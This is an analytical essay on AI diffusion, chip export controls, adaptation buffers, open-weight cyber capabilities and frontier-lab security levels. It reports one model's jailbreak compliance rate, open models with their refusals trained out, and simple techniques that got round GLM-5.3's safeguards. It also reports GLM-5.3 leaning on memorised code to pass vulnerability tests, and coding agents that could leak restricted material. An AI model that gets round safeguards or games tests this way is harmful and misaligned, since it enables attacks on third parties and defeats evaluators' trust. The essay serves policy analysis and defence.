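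The AI Plus plan could also stall or succeed too well. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer writes that it could stall if there is too little venture capital while local governments are short of cash, or if those governments waste money competing with one another. Singer worries more about success, because fast adoption could put graduates out of work sooner than the state can respond. Urban youth unemployment was already between 13 and 20 percent, according to a question put to Chen. Chen adds that the cities adopting AI fastest depend on migrant workers who aren't registered there, so their officials have little political reason to care if those workers lose their jobs. Singer notes, though, that the plan asks for assessments of the risk to employment. The faster adopter takes the bigger risk on resilience, which Anthropic's paper lists as the fourth front of competition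 but doesn't discuss.

### Should America sell its technology to everyone?

A country can also try to stay ahead by spreading its technology abroad. Chip makers, Nvidia above all, argue that foreign sales keep America ahead in two ways. The revenue pays for the next generation of chips, and foreign developers who build on American chips, software and models find it hard to switch. The Run Faster coalition made the revenue argument in the 1990s, and chip makers have added the one about dependence. Daniel Castro, in an article summarised by ITIF, thinks export controls have caused China some friction but have also sped up its drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened rival AI ecosystems. He wants a strategy built on innovation, investment and wider American influence.

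Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to selling to friendly countries. Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls on China, also wants Washington to promote American AI everywhere else before cheap Chinese systems take hold. Some Chinese strategists reason the same way. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with government officials, urges China to win markets in countries between the two powers by selling as cheaply as possible, "even at a loss if necessary".

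In the dispute over selling chips to China, Anthropic replies to the chip makers that compute is the scarce input, and that talent, data and clever algorithms are of little use without enough of it. Like Anson Ho of Epoch AI, it points out that finding better methods also takes compute, so it doubts that a shortage of compute will make Chinese laboratories inventive enough to catch up.

The arithmetic supports this reply as long as chips are in short supply. Suppose America starts with 16 units of compute to China's one, the ratio the Institute for Progress estimated, and sells China one unit. America would then have 15 units and China two, a ratio of 7.5 to one. America's lead before any distillation would shrink from about 13 months to about nine and a half. To get back to 16 to one, America would need to go from 15 units to 32, and the revenue from a single unit couldn't pay for that.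 If American buyers would take every chip Nvidia can make, selling one to China also brings in little extra money.

This example leaves out growth in supply and the many chips that Chinese firms would use to serve customers instead of training frontier models. But when a follower has far less compute than the leader, a shipment that hardly matters to the leader can still double what the follower has.

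### Huawei, Nvidia and Chinese models abroad

Chip makers could answer that China will buy from Huawei, its main domestic supplier, if it can't buy from Nvidia. So it matters how much Huawei can make. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans that puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period if Nvidia's more than doubled, but Huawei would be falling further behind. Google and Amazon make AI chips too, so the gap with American suppliers as a whole would be wider. Companies' plans can change, though, and Anthropic picked a figure that supports its argument.

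The best evidence for the chip makers' case is market share. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia interview, Chen says that Chinese suppliers had less than 10 percent of China's market for AI chips before the American controls of 2022, and nearly 50 percent three years later. The controls seem to have given Chinese chip makers many more customers, which helps answer the question Sullivan's defence of the controls left open. Chen thinks the controls created a "sense of urgency" that may harm American interests in the long run, even though they have slowed China's leading laboratories.

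Chen's figures and Anthropic's can both be right, because half of a market that American sellers can barely enter may still be a small amount of compute. If so, the controls have cost America sales and created a competitor that is still far too small to replace Nvidia. Selling to China would be much easier to defend if Huawei could supply similar chips in similar numbers, as other countries could with desktop computers in the 1990s.

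Selling China more American chips probably would not make it dependent on them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow the push for self-sufficiency. If that view is typical, Chinese firms would use American chips to build better models now while their suppliers kept working on replacements. Anthropic also fears that American chips would free Huawei to export its own older ones. Dependence gives Washington influence mainly if it might cut off the supply. It has already done that to China, and other buyers who saw it may want a second supplier too.

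DeepSeek's V4 model shows how hard it is to tell how far China has moved away from Nvidia. Chen says that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips and didn't train it on Nvidia's. In May 2026, Anthropic cited American government and press reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips. If both mean V4, they disagree about how it was trained. A laboratory can train a model on one maker's chips and run it on another's, so good performance on Huawei hardware wouldn't show which chips DeepSeek used for training.

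Selling American chips to friendly countries can also help Chinese laboratories. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Export law allowed this at the time because it covered selling chips but not renting time on them. American chips abroad therefore spread American influence only if someone checks who is using them.

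Chinese open-weight models are the main competition to American ones abroad, and they have gained ground. Singer reports that some leading Silicon Valley companies favour Alibaba's Qwen, and the reported White House proposal to ban Chinese models is another sign that Americans use them. Anthropic replies that businesses still use Chinese models less than closed frontier models, and that investors have begun to ask how Chinese laboratories will make money. It also thinks those laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed.

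Popular open models don't necessarily create much dependence, since anyone who has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides. A country that builds its data centres on Huawei's chips is harder to win back. Chen worries that DeepSeek and Huawei will develop models and chips together at home, then export both to poorer countries, where price matters most. If that happens, American controls will have helped cause it. But with output at 4 percent of Nvidia's, Huawei would have to choose between supplying those countries and supplying Chinese laboratories.

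### Relying on AI before it is secure

People who want faster adoption assume that the AI will work reliably, but many small American businesses are not checking whether it does. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through its training programme. Among those using AI, 42 percent used it for financial analysis and business planning, up from 18 percent in 2024. But 74 percent had no formal policy on how employees may use it, so their staff have no formal rules on matters such as which customer records they can paste into a chatbot. Only 15 percent of all the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations, which limits the damage for now. Owners who joined a Goldman Sachs programme are probably better organised than most, so formal policies may be even rarer among small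 businesses generally.

Many small businesses came to depend on AI before policies for it were in place. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78 percent of small businesses using AI thought that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75 percent thought it would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business and against a patchwork of state AI laws, so these findings help its case. Still, they suggest that many owners would resist losing an AI tool even if it turned out to be insecure.

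Which model a firm adopts also affects its security. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a 2025 DeepSeek model with a common trick for getting around safeguards, and the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic, which reports the result, competes with DeepSeek, but the government ran the test. A company that puts such a model in charge of its email or accounts gives anyone who can send the model a message a chance to misuse it. American models are harder to trick, but firms that use them still need a policy for their staff.

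Adoption can also improve security when skilled people use AI to look for flaws, as it did with Firefox's bug fixes. So speed is most dangerous where adoption grows faster than skills, and a deadline makes that more likely. Experts in China have begun to worry about some of these dangers. Singer reports that a government standards body there has convened specialists to study risks ranging from emotional dependence on AI companions to terrorists' misuse of open models.

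During the 2025 national university entrance exam, Chinese technology companies switched off AI functions across the country for a few days to stop students cheating. This was a nuisance at most, because few people needed the tools to do their jobs. If AI agents do reach 90 percent penetration by 2030, turning them off for four days because of a serious flaw would shut down a good part of the economy, so officials might leave the flawed system running.

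## What happens when dangerous capabilities spread as fast as useful ones?

The obsolescence argument is roughly true for a company competing for customers, but Sella Nevo pointed out that it isn't true for someone who wants to do harm. A criminal trying to break into a hospital's computers needs a model that can beat that hospital's defences, and that model becomes less useful only if the defences improve.

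A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous in some respect, however good newer models are. Governments worry most about models that can hack well or help someone make a biological weapon. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government has a frontier target when it cares about who owns the best models, and a fixed-capability target when it wants to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from people who would use it. Developing AI faster helps with a frontier target, but it does much less for a fixed-capability target and brings forward the day when somebody first has the ability.

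### How a capability spreads while the leader stays ahead

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies photographs with 93 percent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

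As compute efficiency rises, more people can afford to train a model to any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys better performance than before, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once its performance passes a certain level, and that a giant company, a mid-sized firm and a lone enthusiast each spend a fixed amount on training. The giant reaches that level first, the mid-sized firm later, and the enthusiast eventually. By then the giant is far past that level and still ahead of the others, but all three have the dangerous ability.

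At the rate quoted earlier for stolen models, a dangerous model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $2 million to match in four years. But this assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption that Pilz and colleagues later drop. Once someone publishes a model's weights, everyone else pays only to run it. Open-weight developers are only months behind the frontier, so enthusiasts don't have to wait years for a comparable model.

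The performance effect also helps defenders, because the leader can use its better model to find and fix weaknesses before owners of worse models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity but are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. The leader's advantage in quality also shrinks if there is a limit to how well a task can be done, though a company with more chips can still run more copies of its model.

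### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the same idea "preparation time".

Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely by tracking chips and locking up weights. She compares the problem to a world in which each new bomb design needed less uranium than the last. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Permanent restriction would therefore become steadily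 more intrusive and less effective.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adding that limits on diffusion block good uses along with bad ones. They would keep limits but want societies to put more effort into coping with what gets through.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay wide release, as American laboratories already do by keeping their best models closed. Or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability before it arrives, so that preparation starts sooner. She suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity and offers these as rough ideas.

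### When defences take longer than the buffer

Suppose a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, and the defences against it take nine months to build and install. Models that anyone can download lag the frontier by about seven months on average. At that pace, attackers would have the capability two months before the defences were ready.

If the lag shrinks to four months, the exposed period grows from two months to five, even though the threat and the defences have not changed.

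If progress doubles in speed but the lag stays at seven months, each threshold still leaves the public exposed for two months, but thresholds come twice as often. If the interval between thresholds fell from 12 months to six, for example, the public would be exposed for a third of the time instead of a sixth. The lag could also halve, as it would if followers always stayed the same number of doublings behind.

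| Case | New threshold every | Wide availability after | Exposed months per threshold | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 months | 7 months | 2 | 17% |
| Lag shrinks | 12 months | 4 months | 5 | 42% |
| Progress doubles, lag fixed | 6 months | 7 months | 2 | 33% |
| Progress doubles, lag halves | 6 months | 3.5 months | 5.5 | 92% |

These figures assume that defenders can work on two thresholds at once. If the same people have to finish preparing for one threshold before starting on the next, and a new threshold arrives every six months, they fall further behind each time. With the lag fixed at seven months, they are exposed for two months on the first threshold, five on the second and eight on the third. Toner raises a similar concern when she warns that several new threats within a few years could overwhelm the strategy.

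Faster progress also helps defenders, because with a fixed seven-month lag it puts their frontier models further ahead of the attackers' models. If those models helped defenders finish the work in seven months instead of nine, the exposed period would disappear. So a lot depends on whether AI speeds up defensive work as much as it speeds up the arrival of new threats. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that institutions already take years to respond to a new technology and may not speed up along with AI. They also acknowledge that rapid progress could improve forecasting and push governments to act.

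In hacking, progress has sped up and the lag has shrunk at the same time. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then saw two new models beat even that trend. The lag of open-weight models is now four to seven months, as already noted, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

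### Mythos Preview and the models that caught up with it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It also warned that such capabilities would soon spread to less careful developers.

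Anthropic was trying to create an adaptation buffer and use it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about Mythos' ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, known as exploits, and combine them. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

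On 9 June, the date of its *System Card* (2026) for the new models, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Glasswing's partners therefore had a head start of about nine weeks on the public. The public still didn't get everything the partners had, because Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview sooner in some skills than in others. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 four days after Fable 5 came out. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos in narrow tests of spotting flaws. AISI's broader tests placed it much lower, level with Anthropic models from February 2026 or November 2025, depending on the test.

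Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but still couldn't do what had worried Anthropic most. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. It never produced the most severe kind of exploit, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. It also completed an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven in ten.

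Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights about two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

| Test | Skill | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
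| Anthropic's own test | Building working exploits | 12% | 14% | – |
| ExploitBench | Building working exploits | 54.4% | – | 78.0% |

The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Z.AI, as reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos Preview's score comes from DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports Anthropic's own comparison from September. *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, gives raw counts of 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance.

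On Anthropic's own test, an open-weight model was about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, less than five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has reasons to make Chinese models look dangerous. But according to The Straits Times, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, which is consistent with Anthropic's result.

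Some of GLM-5.3's skill may come from memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which Irregular, an AI security company, planted flaws in well-known open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too. The developers of a later test avoided this problem by writing the software from scratch, so no model could have seen it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 found 86 percent of the planted flaws per run and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent, while none of the five closed models exceeded 86 percent. Those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test doesn't show how the Chinese models compare with Mythos.

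Meanwhile the frontier had advanced, consistent with the obsolescence argument. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different test. A government that could get GPT-6 Astra would have little use for GLM-5.3, but criminals can get GLM-5.3 for free.

AI models may already have crossed a new threshold in hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, although its builders had not planted a way in. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168. AISI lists many caveats, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders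 were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one with similar skills should appear between March and June 2027.

### What attackers have done so far

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate roughly eight times that of the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure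 around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

The rise in reported breaches began within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, as one would expect if a buffer had run out, but the timing doesn't prove that it had. The NCSC said that attackers were using cheap open models, but also illicitly resold access to models, which can include closed ones. Part of the rise may also come from better detection and reporting.

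The NCSC's description of the attacks is fairly reassuring. It said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. In the worked example, this means that the defences against most current attacks already exist, and the nine months are the time it takes to get people to use them. Familiar attacks can still do a lot of damage to an organisation that never installed those defences, especially if attacks are now cheap enough to try on everyone.

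The small share of known flaws that attackers exploit is also a weak argument against alarm, because the number exploited is rising. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, and that the share exploited stayed near 1.4 percent. By this measure, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws, against fewer than 700 of the 2025 flaws. The extra discoveries still make software safer in the long run if most of the new flaws would otherwise have gone undiscovered, provided that someone fixes them.

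### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

So far, people are finding software flaws much faster than they are fixing them. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent were marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't show yet, but the backlog is probably still large.

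Companies with big engineering teams do much better. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume. Small open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers, who have to check that a reported flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. Anthropic's support went mainly to finding flaws. It committed up to $100 million of model use to Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can also use the model to write repairs, but somebody still has to review them.

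Users then have to install the repairs. A browser updates itself within days, while a hospital may run a scanner on the same software for ten years, so no single number like nine months can describe both. Installation is also the hardest part to speed up with a better model, because it depends on budgets, maintenance schedules and whether anyone is in charge of it.

### Biological risk

Defenders have fewer ways to use a frontier model for protection in biology than in software, because a software company can release a fix overnight but a vaccine needs trials and factories. The preparations Toner lists for biological attacks are mostly slow physical work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, building systems to detect outbreaks, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Most of this work doesn't depend on AI, and it would also help against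 natural epidemics.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for one such capability had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Specialised biological models are also a concern, and Pilz and colleagues note that they can need far less computing than the most capable general models. AlphaFold, a protein model, needed about a thousandth of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-3, so a government that watches only the largest training runs would miss models like it.

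Developers can remove dangerous biological material from the training data so that a model never learns it, a safeguard that probably isn't available for hacking. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite experiments in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of the subject, and one method used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The filtering also removed a lot of harmless text, and a version of the idea didn't work when other researchers applied it to one of OpenAI's open models. In cybersecurity, attacking a program takes much the same knowledge as protecting it, so filtering that knowledge out might leave the model useless to defenders.

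### Safeguards that users can remove

A closed model's developer can refuse requests, monitor customers, ban accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues explain that almost none of this works for an open-weight model. Users can switch off its filters, and people have already shared thousands of open text models with the refusals trained out. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images, the clearest evidence so far that open release can cause lasting harm.

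Current Chinese models hardly need modifying to be misused. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic found that relatively simple techniques got round its safeguards, according to The Straits Times. In tests by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, the earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It was harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but that doesn't protect against someone running a modified copy on their own machine.

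Unauthorized people also get access to closed models through resold accounts, and some users write prompts that get around the safeguards, but the developer can respond. Anthropic can close a resold account the day it finds one, whereas Z.AI can't do anything about a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's computer.

### What wide release gives to everyone else

Most of the people who gain from open models are not criminals. AISI worries about the risks of these models but also lists their benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to a foreign company, adapt the model to its needs, and rely on it because nobody can withdraw it. AISI also uses open weights for some of its own safety work. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier, and they list decentralising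 power as another advantage of openness.

Open models are also cheap. On the tasks that both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost AISI an estimated $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The lower price helps anyone who has to check a lot of code on a small budget. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article, notes that Z.AI released a service for scanning code for flaws along with GLM-5.3, and that the model could be very useful to companies securing their systems. Low prices help attackers too, but many were already using stolen accounts.

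Project Glasswing left out most of the world's defenders. All eleven launch partners are American. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three tiers of access for security professionals, which suggests that it recognised the problem. But an American company still decides who qualifies. A bank or an electricity company in a small country may wait a long time for approval, or never get it, while the criminals attacking it use whatever they can find. An open model that it can download today might help it more than a better model that it can't get.

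The case for openness is strong where defenders have been shut out and can act on what they find. It is weaker where too few people are available to fix flaws, because more reports don't help a volunteer who already has a backlog. It hardly applies to biology, where a member of the public with a capable model can't do much to protect anyone.

In a staged release, a developer gives trusted users access first, watches for problems, and publishes the weights later. Both camps can partly accept this compromise, and Casper and colleagues want more research on how to do it. Z.AI did a short version with GLM-5.3, delaying the open release by two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the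 delay with the standing access programmes of American laboratories.

A delay like this is useful only if defenders use it. Two weeks is enough for a well-run software company to scan its main products and fix the worst flaws, but the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were too short for most of the volunteers on Anthropic's ledger. To give maintainers enough time, a developer could publish a model's weights once they had repaired the serious flaws it had found, instead of on a date fixed in advance. That could take many months, and the developer would lose customers to any rival that didn't wait.

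## How much speed does security cost a laboratory, and what does weak security cost?

Holding back a model gives defenders more time only if nobody steals it. Guarding it takes money and computing power and slows the people building the next one. The leading companies are only months apart, so each has to decide how much delay it can accept and which attackers to prepare for.

### RAND's five levels

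RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attackers into five groups by the resources they can commit to a single operation, and sets a security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale in their study of algorithmic insights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical operation | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks | $10,000 |
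| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

RAND is less confident about level 5, the top level. A laboratory at level 4 can "likely" stop most attacks of the kind in its row, but one at level 5 could only "plausibly" claim to. Every level combines several measures, because an attacker needs only one way in.

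The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most in a contest between countries. The most capable states can mount operations like those in the fourth row more than 100 times a year. Each costs up to $10 million, about a fiftieth of the computing cost of a frontier training run, so stealing from a laboratory at level 3 is cheaper than training a model even if most attempts fail. To steal from a laboratory at level 4, a state would need one of its few top-priority operations, which could cost as much as training its own model. It might still prefer theft if it had too few chips to train one.

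Google ties its plans to this scale most explicitly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, and never level 5. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's lists of specific measures, and says its actual security may often exceed these minimums.

Other companies have their own thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capabilities needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic also ties its security measures to capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

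Outsiders can't easily tell what security these policies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores cover written commitments, so a company could be more or less secure than its policy suggests. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which may encourage vague promises because they are harder to break.

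### How protection slows the work

The lowest security levels barely slow a laboratory. To protect algorithmic insights at these levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include encrypted laptops, security training and proper exit procedures for staff, which most companies should have anyway. The restrictions become noticeable at level 3, where researchers can't use their own devices or plug in removable drives, and software limits copying and screenshots. At level 4, it takes two people to open the most sensitive material, research networks have no outside connection, and staff can work remotely only from approved places. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, and some staff might have to live on site.

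Restricting access slows work even when everyone cooperates. An engineer who can't open the weights has to ask someone who can. In a compartmentalized laboratory, a researcher might spend months on a better way to clean data without hearing that a colleague's new training method has made that work unnecessary.

The restrictions have to cover AI agents too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could show a researcher material from a closed compartment. Limiting what an agent can read would make it less useful, and OpenAI's researchers valued their best coding agents at nearly a third of their compute. The RAND team held its expert workshop in May 2025, when agents did much less of the work, so compartments probably slow research more now than they did then.

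Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that American AI companies can't require government security clearances for everyone involved, because too many of their essential people aren't citizens. Such a rule could destroy the advantage it was meant to protect. Even at level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest requiring clearances or an equivalent check only for people who handle specific insights.

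Limits on what leaves a data centre seem to slow a laboratory less, because almost nobody needs to take the model's weights out. Suppose the weights fill a two-terabyte file and the model sends its customers a million word fragments a second, or about four megabytes. A thief who could use all of that traffic to smuggle out the weights would have the whole file in under six days. A cap on traffic alone therefore can't protect a popular model, and the data centre also has to check that what goes out looks like ordinary answers. Brundage suggests letting approved types of query and response through and holding everything else for review.

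A model that works on code inside the data centre and sends out only short reports could run under a much tighter cap on outgoing data. At 50 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take 15 months. Staff would lose some convenience, but they could still use the model all day.

### Why companies tighten security gradually

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote the essay in early 2025. He uses "security doomers" for people who think companies can't keep skilled state hackers out, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He takes their view seriously because Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the American government, and because AI software is complicated and changes constantly.

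Brundage also thinks companies are right to care how much security measures disrupt their work. If a measure slowed research by 50 percent, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor, the company couldn't accept it. No company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader is three months ahead and security halves its speed, the rival catches up in six months. A 10 percent slowdown would let the leader stay ahead for 30 months. Brundage uses the 50 percent figure as an illustration, not a measurement, and he thinks most individual measures would be far less disruptive. But adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive, so companies gradually add the measures they think they can manage.

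Brundage expects this approach to leave very powerful models within reach of state hackers. A company pays the whole cost of protecting its models but bears only part of the harm if they are stolen. If a foreign state steals a model and nobody finds out, the company's reputation and sales don't suffer, but the damage to national security could be large. The competitor most likely to overtake a slow American laboratory is another American laboratory, which probably isn't stealing from it.

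Because patience for security is limited, Brundage would focus mostly on protecting model weights. The weights file is too big to memorise, and nearly everyone who uses the model, including most researchers, can do so without direct access to it. Algorithmic secrets leak much more easily, and they are valuable only because they help people build better weights or get more out of them. He would still protect some secrets for a while, but he doubts that companies can realistically protect most of them.

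Brundage's best evidence that strong protection can coexist with heavy use comes from cryptography. Companies that vouch for the identity of websites hold secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and they routinely keep these keys safe while billions of people rely on them every day. But a key is tiny and can stay in one specialised device, while a model's weights have to be in the memory of many chips at once. "Confidential computing", which protects data even from whoever runs the machine, might make similar protection possible for weights. When Brundage wrote, it didn't yet work for weights of production size, and nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers.

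Brundage thinks weights are worth guarding even though rivals can distil a model, because distillation doesn't always produce an equally good copy and some attackers will still want the weights themselves.

### What Google will slow down for

Google is unusually open about this trade-off. When it announced an earlier version of the framework, it said that matching security to the risk would help it balance safety against "access and innovation" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current version, it gives a reason for the security level it recommends at each threshold.

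| What the model can do | Level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal the model |
| Give major help with severe cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and adaptation make costlier security probably not worthwhile |
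| Change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | 3 | A thief could build stronger models with it, but the speed-up also depends on the systems around the model |
| Replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | 4 | A thief could quickly reach far more powerful AI, so exceptional security is worth a substantial cost |

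Google created level 2+ by adding protections against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's level 2. These include background checks, dedicated insider-threat teams, and exercises that imitate the most capable hacking groups. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this a higher bar than before and one of the update's main improvements.

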